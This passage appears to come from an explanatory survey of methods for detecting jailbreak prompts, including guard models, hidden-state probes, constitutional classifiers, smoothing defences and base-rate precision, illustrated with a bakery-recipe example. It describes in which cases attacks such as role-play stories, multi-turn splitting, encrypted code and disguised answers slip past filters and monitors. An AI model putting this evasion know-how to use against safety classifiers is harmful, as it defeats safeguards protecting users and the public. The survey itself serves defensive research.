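Attackers can't always delete these traces without weakening the attack. CodeMimicry lost most of its success on GPT-4o without its order not to refuse, as BreakFun did without its code structure. But none of the traces proves bad intent, since teachers write puzzles and novelists do research.

### Matching known templates

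Suppose that an attacker puts two different 12-word requests into the same 150-word wrapper. Each prompt has 162 words, and the two prompts are identical except for the request, so the share of text they have in common is

150 / (150 + 12) = 92.6%.

The share would be 71% with a 30-word wrapper and 98% with a 500-word wrapper, so prompts that reuse a longer wrapper look more alike.

A template matcher uses this overlap. The defender collects known wrappers, removes capitals and punctuation, and cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The matcher cuts every new prompt the same way and flags it if the proportion of runs it shares with any stored wrapper is above a threshold. Runs work better than single words because unrelated prompts have many words in common but very few five-word runs. A 162-word prompt contains 158 runs. A 12-word request in the middle affects 16 of them,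 so two attacks that use the same wrapper still share 142 runs, or about 90%.

This method is fast, and it can show a human reviewer which known wrapper it found. But it ignores the request itself, so a harmless question about scones gets almost the same score as a harmful request in the same wrapper. The matcher can also recognise only wrappers that someone has already collected.

A template matcher's value depends on how closely real attacks follow fixed patterns. Xu and colleagues grouped jailbreak methods by how many different prompts each can produce for one request. DAN and CodeAttack can produce fewer than ten, ReNeLLM and DeepInception between ten and 100, and PAIR more than 100. Xu and colleagues argue that most methods still depend on strategies designed by people, which reuse fixed patterns and are therefore easier to detect. This is plausible, but they did not test it with a template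 matcher.

### Guard models and content filters

A guard model checks for harmful meaning instead of familiar text. Developers make one by further training a language model on examples labelled with kinds of harm, such as violence or hate speech. The system blocks any prompt or answer that the guard labels unsafe.

Most jailbreak papers test a model without any such filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, added six filters to see how many attacks would still get through. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and ten attack methods against seven models. These are the shares of prompts that four of the filters flagged before GPT-4 Turbo could answer:

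| Attack | OpenAI's moderation filter | Llama Guard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 73% | 88% | 15% | 99% |
| ReNeLLM | 34% | 92% | 3% | 97% |
| CodeChameleon | 1% | 39% | 0% | 97% |
| PAIR | 57% | 62% | 61% | 93% |

CodeChameleon is a code-completion attack that encrypts the request and includes a function for decrypting it. OpenAI's filter almost never flagged it, probably because the prompt contains few openly harmful words. GradSafe pairs the prompt with an agreeable reply and checks the model's gradients for a characteristic pattern. It failed on all three wrappers that rely on stories or code. The reasoning model o3, used as a general-purpose judge, caught nearly everything.

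A fifth filter, InjecGuard, provides better evidence that scaffolding can give a request away. Its developers trained it to recognise attempts to manipulate a model. It flagged every CodeChameleon prompt sent to GPT-4 Turbo, but only 24% of the prompts from TAP, which rewrites requests in fluent prose. It also flagged only 47% of the harmful requests when they were undisguised. InjecGuard was poor at recognising harm, so it seems to have reacted to CodeChameleon's strange form.

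Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. One of those filters, PromptGuard, flagged close to 100% of most attacks, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its flags don't help tell the two apart. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on o3, which took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. Small differences in the published results also deserve little weight, because some of the numbers conflict. For example, Llama Guard flagged 92% of ReNeLLM's prompts to GPT-4 Turbo, yet the same row lists 21% as passing both the prompt check and the answer check.

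### Which successful attacks a guard stops

Xu and colleagues measured how much a defence reduces an attack's success. If an attack succeeds at a rate α without the defence and α_d with it, the defence success rate is

ν = (α − α_d) / α.

An attack that falls from 60% to 6%, for example, gives a defence success rate of 90%. These are some of the results for Llama Guard when it protected two small models:

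| Attack | Different prompts per request | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | Fewer than 10 | 96% | 93% |
| CipherChat | Fewer than 10 | 90% | 22% |
| GPTFuzzer | 10 to 100 | 98% | 96% |
| ReNeLLM | 10 to 100 | 59% | 27% |
| PAP (persuasive arguments) | 10 to 100 | 33% | 36% |
| PAIR | More than 100 | 25% | 0% |

Llama Guard did much worse against ReNeLLM in Xu and colleagues' tests than in Xin and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different requests and target models, and they also counted different things. Xin and colleagues counted every prompt the filter flagged, including ones the model would have refused anyway. Xu and colleagues counted only the attacks that the filter stopped and that would otherwise have succeeded. Prompts that get past a model's own training may also be harder for a filter to recognize as harmful.

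The table suggests that Llama Guard is better at stopping rigid attacks, meaning those with few variants. Across the study's 13 attacks, it stopped an average of 81% of otherwise successful attempts for the four methods with the fewest variants, 73% for the six in the middle and 21% for the three with the most. These averages are calculated from the published results for both models.

However, rigid attacks also often leave the harmful request visible. CodeAttack, for example, puts the original request into its template, where a guard may be able to read it. The three most varied methods use another language model to write their prompts, and that model can reword the request or spread it over a conversation. Llama Guard may therefore be detecting the request itself rather than a familiar template. CipherChat is rigid but hides the words, and Llama Guard stopped only 22% of its successes on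 Llama-3-8B, which fits this explanation, but it stopped 90% on Mistral-7B.

### Rebuilding the request from a summary

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, designed a detector that looks for a different trace, the difficulty of summarising a disguised request. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts the prompt Q into a structured summary S, which lists what the prompt contains and what it asks for.
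2. A second call to the model sees only S and tries to write the original prompt again. The result is Q̂.
3. A third call compares Q, S and Q̂ and looks for missing, weakened or distorted information.
4. A separate check reads the original prompt and judges directly whether it is harmful.

The system blocks the prompt if either the comparison or the direct check gives a bad result.

Suppose someone hides the question about the biscuit recipe in an unfinished program. The summary might include only that the user wants to complete a Python function that reads a list of words. The rebuilt prompt is then an ordinary programming exercise without the list's contents. By comparing the two prompts, the detector can find that something important is missing without having to interpret the hidden question.

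Yin and colleagues support this with a short proof. Let f be the process that makes the summary, and φ(Q) some important feature of the prompt, such as the question hidden in the code. If

f(Q₁) = f(Q₂) but φ(Q₁) ≠ φ(Q₂),

then no method that sees only the summary can reliably restore the right feature for both prompts. If a program that asks about the recipe and one that asks about opening hours have the same summary, the rebuilt versions cannot tell them apart. The proof guarantees only that lost information stays lost. It doesn't guarantee that the summary will lose anything in an attack, or that it will keep everything in a harmless prompt.

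The researchers tested the whole system and its two halves with Qwen2.5-72B. These are the success rates of three attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Rebuilding only | Direct check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DAN role-play | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

Rebuilding the prompt stopped nearly all the code attacks that had worked but made almost no difference to role-play attacks. A DAN prompt is coherent, though long and odd, so a summary can preserve the user's request that the model play an unrestricted character and answer a certain question. The prompt rebuilt from that summary will then contain much the same request.

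The undefended rate of 15.2% for CodeAttack may be too low, because the published rates for its separate encodings average more than that. This doesn't affect the main finding, since the stack encoding alone fell from 96.9% to 0.2% with the full system.

DoubtProbe wrongly refused an average of 1.9% of harmless requests across two collections, one of general instructions and one of requests that look suspicious. Neither consisted of puzzles and unfinished programs, which are the harmless prompts most likely to lose information in a summary. The system added only about 5% to the response time because it runs while the main model writes its answer. The user sees that answer after the checks finish.

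### Is rigidity the real giveaway?

The DAN results are a useful test of whether detectors catch wrappers, because Yin and colleagues built the prompts by inserting questions into existing templates. The wrapper text was therefore fixed and well known, and a template matcher should recognise it easily. The rebuilding step still missed nearly all of the DAN prompts. Llama Guard 4, a recent guard model, also did poorly, reducing DAN's success rate only from 42.8% to 32.8%, a defence success rate of 23%. It reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 15.2% to 5.0%, or by 67%.

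CodeChameleon is also evidence against rigidity as a general explanation. It uses a standard code framework, but OpenAI's moderation filter caught only 1% to 10% of its prompts, depending on the target model.

A template matcher thus needs rigid scaffolding, but other detectors respond to other features. Guard models such as Llama Guard rely heavily on the harmful request being visible. DoubtProbe's rebuilding step relies on the prompt having a complicated structure that a summary will damage, and InjecGuard seems to react to text that looks like an attempt at manipulation. CodeAttack is easy to detect because it has a fixed template, a complicated structure and, in some versions, a readable request. A fluent story written afresh for each request contains the fewest signs that a text-based detector can use.

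No experiment in these studies isolates the effect of rigid wording. A test could have a model paraphrase a single wrapper many times while keeping the request and the type of disguise the same. If detection fell sharply, fixed wording would be the main giveaway, but if it stayed high, the detector would be responding to the scenario or the request.

### Separating the goal from the framing

Even when the disguise varies, it may leave a consistent trace inside the model. *Hiding in Plain Text* looks for this trace in fluent prompts that follow no fixed template. Its method tries to split a model's hidden state into one part for what the user wants and another for how the user presents it, and then checks only the second part.

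The researchers first needed prompts whose goal and framing they could change separately. They took jailbreaks written by PAIR and a set of harmless requests, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them in two ways, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other the same. In the bakery example, one pair might have the same novelist ask about biscuits and about scones, while another might have a novelist and a teacher ask about the same biscuit. The final set had 6,269 prompts and more than 86,000 pairs of each kind.

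They then trained a small network that reads a hidden state from the unchanged language model and produces a goal vector v_g and a framing vector v_f. Training minimises

loss = contrast + λ₁ · overlap + λ₂ · reconstruction error.

The contrast term pulls the framing vectors of two prompts together if they share a framing and pushes them apart if they don't, and it does the same for goal vectors. The overlap term penalizes framing and goal vectors that point in similar directions. The last term requires the two vectors together to contain enough information to rebuild the original hidden state.

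The detector, FrameShield, learns what ordinary framing looks like from about 1,200 harmless prompts. It shifts and rescales each new framing vector, giving z, and calculates

s = ‖z − PPᵀz‖²,

where PPᵀz is the part of z that lies along the directions in which harmless prompts vary most. A high score means that the framing is unusual in ways that harmless prompts seldom are. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile for harmless framings, so it should wrongly flag about 5% of harmless prompts that resemble the reference set.

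Across eight language models, the better of FrameShield's two versions classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, compared with between 59% and 75% for JBShield, an earlier method that also uses activations. FrameShield has no list of forbidden topics, so in principle it can catch a familiar disguise around a new kind of request.

But the separation between framing and goal is far from complete. In Llama-3-8B, a prompt's framing accounted for 22% of the variation in its framing vector, and its goal accounted for 18%, so FrameShield may be reacting partly to harmful goals. The jailbreaks also all came from PAIR or from GPT-4.1, which wrote new framings in a similar style. The detector could have learned features of that style that a story from another source would lack.

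### Probes for hidden states

A hidden-state probe uses the same internal information more directly. The defender runs the model on prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, records a hidden state h for each, and fits a small classifier such as

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model already computes h for every prompt, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

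In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a probe called Hidden State Guard performed best. On the two small models, it stopped 100% of the successful attacks by CodeAttack and by persuasive arguments, at least 99% of ReNeLLM's and at least 96% of PAIR's. The probe caught nearly all of these attacks despite their varied wording, which suggests that they leave a common trace in the model.

Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Zhou and colleagues but don't say which prompts they trained the probe on, so it is unclear what the probe learned to recognise. If the training set included examples of the same attacks, the near-perfect scores show that the probe can recognise disguises it was trained on, which is much easier than catching new ones. The probe did badly on two attacks, possibly because they looked unlike the training examples. It stopped only 32% and 46% of otherwise successful attacks by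 ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over a conversation, and 20% and 49% of those by MultiJail, which translates the request into other languages.

Xu and colleagues also plotted the hidden states of successful prompts. Each attack method formed its own cluster in an early layer, and all the jailbreaks were clearly separate from harmless prompts in a deep layer. This is consistent with early layers representing a wrapper's form and later ones representing something the attacks share, but a two-dimensional plot is only a rough guide to such complicated data.

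Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found similar differences across several kinds of model. They arranged the hidden states from one layer in a three-dimensional table X, with one axis for the prompts, one for the position of each token and one for the numbers in the hidden state. They then approximated the table as a sum of R simple patterns,

X ≈ Σ a_r ∘ b_r ∘ c_r.

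Each list a_r records how strongly pattern r appears in each prompt. A small classifier used these values to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The researchers trained one classifier per layer, so they could see which layer showed the greatest difference between the two.

They used this information to disrupt attacks as well as detect them. When a prompt produced a strong jailbreak signal in certain layers, the system skipped those layers. Skipping them blocked 78% of jailbreaks on a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety training had been undone, and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

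Some models in the study, such as GPT-J, had never had safety training. Because the pattern appeared in them too, the classifier is less likely to have been detecting a warning learned in that training. It may instead have picked up differences in length, style or subject between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. Those differences could be enough to detect today's wrappers, but they are a different signal from the one in the relay study of role-play, which compared harmful and harmless requests in the same wrappers.

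### Checking the answer

An attacker can disguise almost everything about a prompt but still wants a usable answer. If the bakery's assistant reveals the recipe, its reply has to include the flour and the oven temperature. A filter that checks the reply can therefore catch an attack without having to decode the puzzle, program or story in the prompt.

Xin and colleagues' results show the advantage of checking the answers. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 1% of CodeChameleon's prompts to GPT-4 Turbo but 53% of the answers. The attack succeeded 54% of the time, so the filter may have caught most of the harmful answers, but the totals don't prove that the flagged answers were the harmful ones. ReNeLLM was harder for the filter to catch, since it succeeded 90% of the time and the filter flagged 62% of the answers. Llama Guard flagged 90% of them.

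Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check both the prompt and the answer. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may discuss. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making certain chemical weapons. Anthropic uses a language model to generate training examples from these rules, then trains the classifiers on those examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

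That version judged prompts and answers separately, and testers got past it by breaking up the request or having the model disguise its reply. This made the answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who hides the answer from the filter may therefore get a much less useful answer, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could reduce accuracy less. Stronger models also lose less accuracy when jailbroken, so this protection may weaken as models improve.

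The new system's main change is an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. A reply that refers to ingredients by harmless nicknames looks innocent on its own, but much less so next to the prompt that defined the nicknames. The classifier also checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can intervene when the answer starts to combine scattered pieces of a request.

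Reading everything twice is expensive, so the researchers added a cheaper first stage. In the final version, a linear probe monitors the main model's hidden states in every conversation. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. A false alarm from the first stage costs some computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. To stop one unusual token from triggering an alarm, the researchers trained the probe on its average score over a window of M tokens:

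z̄_t = (1/M) Σ (w · h_{t−k} + b), for k = 0 to M − 1.

People tried to break four successive versions with universal jailbreaks for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give:

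| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The counts are too small to rank the last three systems, but they suggest that reading the prompt and answer together works better than reading them separately. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version, which flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial and added about 1% to computing costs. Testers in the main test also found none for the two-stage version without probes, but experts working outside that test later found some with the help of automated tools.

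These results cover a few dangerous subjects, for which Anthropic can write detailed rules, so they don't show that the same system would recognise every harmful answer. Within those subjects, they are the strongest evidence that a defender can catch disguised requests with little overhead. They don't show that the scaffolding reveals the attack, because the classifiers also process the answer.

Anthropic has continued to change its classifiers for newer models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, a month later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

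## When does detection fail?

A detector can fail by missing an attack or by flagging a harmless prompt. It is likely to miss an attack that doesn't contain what it looks for. Many defences were designed against machine-generated suffixes, such as those GCG produces, so they look for strange text or for harmful text confined to one part of the prompt. They can miss a role-play story because it is ordinary prose from beginning to end.

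Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, Discord and GitHub. The prompts relied on role-play, hypothetical settings and rewording, so the results say little about word games or unfinished code. Five of the defences work on a single prompt:

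- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes a tenth of the characters at random in each copy and follows the majority of the resulting answers.
- Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt in steps and runs a safety filter on every shortened version.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a majority vote over seven such copies.
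- Semantic Smoothing takes a vote over seven rewritten versions, such as paraphrases and summaries.
- A perplexity filter blocks a prompt that contains very improbable text.

Erase-and-Check comes with a mathematical guarantee. If an attacker adds a suffix to a harmful prompt P, and the defence deletes enough text to remove it, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. Therefore

Pr(the defence flags P + suffix) ≥ Pr(the filter flags P).

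If someone asks the bakery's assistant "What is the recipe?" and adds a line of gibberish, deleting the gibberish leaves a question that the filter can recognise. But if the question is part of a novelist's story, the rest of the story still disguises it after the defence deletes the last paragraph. In the audit, attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

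The other methods fail on stories for similar reasons. A model can follow a story with spelling mistakes, and a good paraphrase keeps the meaning that makes the story an attack. When a model fills the gaps in a role-play prompt, the most natural words restore the role-play.

These are the attack success rates for single prompts:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
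|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |

With no defence in place, four models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite with 56. No defence made Phi-4 or Granite safe, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

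Some of the differences in the table are noise. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can only block prompts, so they cannot make a model more compliant. Yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma's from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. The models may have answered differently when the researchers ran the prompts again, or the judge may have been inconsistent.

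The audit claims that defences can make models less safe. Its main example is that attack success on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03), but the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so the rise could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 56% to 28% when Self-Denoised Smoothing protected Granite (p < 0.001). That defence hides words in the prompt, which may sometimes remove enough of the disguise to stop an attack.

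### Why a perplexity filter misses stories

A perplexity of 1,000 means that each token was, on average, as hard for a language model to predict as a random pick from 1,000 equally likely tokens. Pratap and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 90% of GCG's strings score above this level. Their own filter scored ten tokens at a time so that a short stretch of gibberish would stand out in a long prompt.

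The perplexity filter detected none of the attacks in 3,000 records. The test was smaller than that number suggests, because the records count the same 100 prompts at five thresholds for each of six models. The filter reads only the prompt, so repeating the test for another target model adds no new evidence. The paper also mentions that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 records, but it doesn't make clear how this fits with the filter detecting no attacks. The heuristic might explain part of the drop from 24% to 11% on Phi-4.

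The main result is still believable because fluent stories should have low perplexity. The attacks scored at or below the level of harmless prompts, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would also block most honest users. The researchers who introduced perplexity filtering had warned that it fails on prompts written by people. The filter might work better on scrambled word puzzles, but harmless puzzles would have equally high perplexity.

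### Spreading the request over a conversation

The sixth defence, a sequential monitor, adds up evidence over several messages. Pratap and colleagues used the rule

G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i),

where ℓ_i is positive if message i looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation, and negative if the reverse is true. The monitor raises an alarm when the total G reaches a threshold. If a customer asks about flour, then resting times, then oven temperatures, each question looks ordinary and the total stays near zero, even though the answers together reveal the recipe.

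The attacks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 four-turn conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those (12.1%). They succeeded 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single prompt without a defence in place. A model's resistance to a story in one message is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave over a conversation.

The monitor's inventors reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. They didn't specify how to combine the evidence from different messages, so the poor result may partly reflect the rule that Pratap and colleagues chose. The audit also reports a 15.1% false positive rate, but this seems to count alarms on attacks that failed, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt an honest customer.

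### Long stories and guard models

Guard models can miss harmful requests disguised as stories. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, assigns each a category of harm and identifies any jailbreak strategy used. Its average F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 87.7% on five collections of prompts, compared with 89.4% for the best of six much larger guard models.

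Zaratiana and colleagues then read a sample of the errors. Several of the misses were harmful requests inside long fictional narratives or role-play, including one that cast the model as a famous novelist. The researchers suspect that the stories' length and sophistication dilute the signal of harm. They did not test this by lengthening a story while keeping its request the same, and they give no count of such misses. If they are right, the extra text that helps a template matcher recognise a wrapper can also make a guard model more likely to miss the request.

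The same study found that detecting a jailbreak strategy was of little use as an independent reason to block a prompt. The guard normally blocks a prompt if it looks unsafe or falls into a category of harm. Adding a rule to block any prompt in which the guard detected a jailbreak strategy raised the F1 score slightly on two collections of mostly harmful prompts. But the average score fell from 87.7% to 87.3%, because the guard also blocked more harmless prompts.

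### How detectors age

A detector trained on past jailbreaks may miss newer ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining the detector every week reduced the share of attacks it missed over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3%, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers trained it on its own labels for the new prompts, without checking them. Using labels from people instead did not improve the results.

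Using last week's detector to label new prompts works only if attacks change gradually, because each new template has to resemble the old ones closely enough to be labeled correctly. In tests on two kinds of automated attack that the detector had not been trained on, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

They also built a second system, "active monitoring", to find new kinds of attack. It starts with a prompt that has drawn a harmful answer, separates the wrapper from the payload and puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapper. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it labels the wrapper a jailbreak. For the bakery, the system might take a story that had revealed the recipe and use it to ask for the alarm code and the suppliers' prices. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers in the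 two unfamiliar attacks.

The detection rates apply to reusable templates. The researchers removed more than 1,000 story-like prompts written for a single purpose, and about 3,000 of the remaining attacks came from 76 templates. A detector can learn these templates far more easily than a story written for one request. Active monitoring would also be less effective against a single-purpose story, because the story may not work with any other request.

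Some jailbreaks have hardly any disguise to detect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* that short, plain questions can also succeed.

### Honest novelists, puzzle-setters and programmers

A more sensitive detector would miss fewer of these jailbreaks, but it would also flag more harmless prompts, especially from people whose work involves role-play, word games, code or fiction.

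Intention analysis shows how badly this can go. It has the model work out what the user wants before answering, which seems a sensible way to see through a disguise. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, compared it with other defences, including their own system, EDDF. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
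| EDDF | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Guard model given a few examples | 80.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.4% | 8.3% |
| Self-reminder | 36.6% | 12.5% |
| Intention analysis | 25.4% | 34.9% |

The 34.9% figure comes from unusually difficult prompts, so it is not an estimate for everyday use. Some of the harmless prompts contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Others were ordinary requests that the researchers had disguised with jailbreak techniques, much as someone might use a DAN prompt to ask for a bakery's opening hours. Xiang and colleagues think the jailbreak templates misled the model about the user's purpose. Real users rarely write such prompts, but the result shows that a model can misjudge a harmless request as malicious because of its disguise.

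Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test of harmless role-play in *SelfGuard*, which introduces a detector for prompts that combine text and images. They wrote 218 harmless prompts that asked for a reply in a particular role or style, or under some other constraint. SelfGuard wrongly flagged 6.9% of them. Of the other detectors tested, two versions of HiddenDetect flagged 8.7% and 11.5%, and JailDAM flagged 34.0%.

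Alarming words caused more false alarms than role-play did. SelfGuard wrongly flagged 18.4% of harmless questions that contained such words, and the other detectors flagged between 44.5% and 81.7%. Detectors may therefore flag a novelist's request for a murder scene more often than a request to play a detective. All the prompts included images, so the rates might differ for text alone.

Models' own refusals show the same weakness. Luo and colleagues turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking for a bomb-shaped cake. Several models refused these harmless requests about 20 percentage points more often than disguised harmful ones. The comparison is rough because the researchers identified refusals by searching for words and phrases such as "illegal", which could also appear in a helpful answer.

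A measured false positive rate also depends on which requests are labelled harmless. Zaratiana and colleagues found that their guard had wrongly flagged a request to act as a marketer because the request began by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. But the guard's correct warning about a request to find a hit man also counted as a false positive, because one of the test collections had labelled that request safe.

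These studies don't show how often a detector interrupts honest puzzle-setters and programmers. Xiang and colleagues disguised harmless requests with methods that included ciphers and code, but someone with a real program to finish would write a different sort of prompt. To measure how often this happens, a developer would need to test the detector on actual puzzles and code.

### When attacks are rare

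Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless prompts usually far outnumber attacks. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, r the share of attacks that the detector catches (its recall) and f its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million prompts there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 95. There are also 999,900 harmless prompts, of which it flags 9,999. The precision is

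95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

More than 99% of the people the detector flags have done nothing wrong. Even if it caught every attack, only 0.99% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could flag at most about one harmless prompt in 10,500.

Anthropic's final classifiers flagged about five in 10,000 prompts of real traffic, so if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, at most one in five flags could be correct. The true share of attacks is unknown, and it could differ greatly between a bakery's assistant and a general-purpose chatbot. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating precision for a plausible range of attack rates. In its example, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 47.6% if attacks make up 1% of cases, but 8.3% if they make up 0.1%.

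Test collections often hide this problem because they contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts. Jing and colleagues published SelfGuard's precision and recall at several thresholds. The figures fit a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, which makes it possible to calculate the false positive rate and the precision for rarer attacks:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Precision when half of inputs are attacks | Precision when one in 10,000 is an attack |
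|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 98.2% | 13.8% | 87.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.45 | 91.7% | 5.5% | 94.3% | 0.17% |
| 0.50 | 68.8% | 0.9% | 98.7% | 0.74% |

At a threshold of 0.50, SelfGuard misses nearly a third of the attacks, and more than 99% of its flags would still be wrong if attacks were that rare.

Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so it also doesn't reflect how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a related field, in which attackers take control of AI agents. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of cases were attacks. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of harmless cases chosen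 to be difficult, so its precision would also depend on what honest users were doing.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends setting a strict limit on false positives and then reporting how many attacks of each type a detector catches. Separate results for each type would show, for example, whether a detector that catches nearly all unfinished programs misses most role-play. The paper also recommends checking the false positive rate on realistic harmless traffic.

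### Adding a second check

A two-stage system like Anthropic's can raise far fewer false alarms than a single check. Suppose the detector from the million-prompt example passes the prompts it flags to a second detector with the same error rates, and the system blocks a prompt only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the system catches 90.25% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.01% of harmless prompts. Precision rises from under 1% to about 47%.

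Two detectors are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the first wrongly flags a violent scene, the second may flag it too, so adding the second helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. The second detector should therefore use different evidence, such as the model's answer if the first uses only the prompt.

Xiang and colleagues provide some evidence that adding a second check improves detection. Their method, EDDF, first summarises the strategy behind a prompt and compares it with the strategies of known attacks. A language model then compares the prompt with the most similar examples and classifies it as harmful or harmless. Without this second step, the false positive rate rose from 2.2% to 36.3%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.7% to 35.4%. But the step needs a capable model. With two smaller models, the false positive rates were 12.7% and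 17.2%.

A system that blocks a prompt when either of two checks flags it catches more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless prompts. Two independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together flag 1.99% of harmless prompts. When Piet and colleagues combined their retrained detector with active monitoring in this way, the share of attacks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. They suggest using active monitoring mainly to find new attacks for human analysts to examine.

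Another option is to run the strict check only where an attack could do damage. The bakery might check only replies that mention its unusual flour. If these made up one reply in 100 and included every successful attack, one in 100 checked replies would be an attack, compared with one in 10,000 of all replies. About 49% of the replies flagged by the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would then be attacks. If the detector flagged a customer's harmless story, the assistant could still finish it but leave out the quantities.
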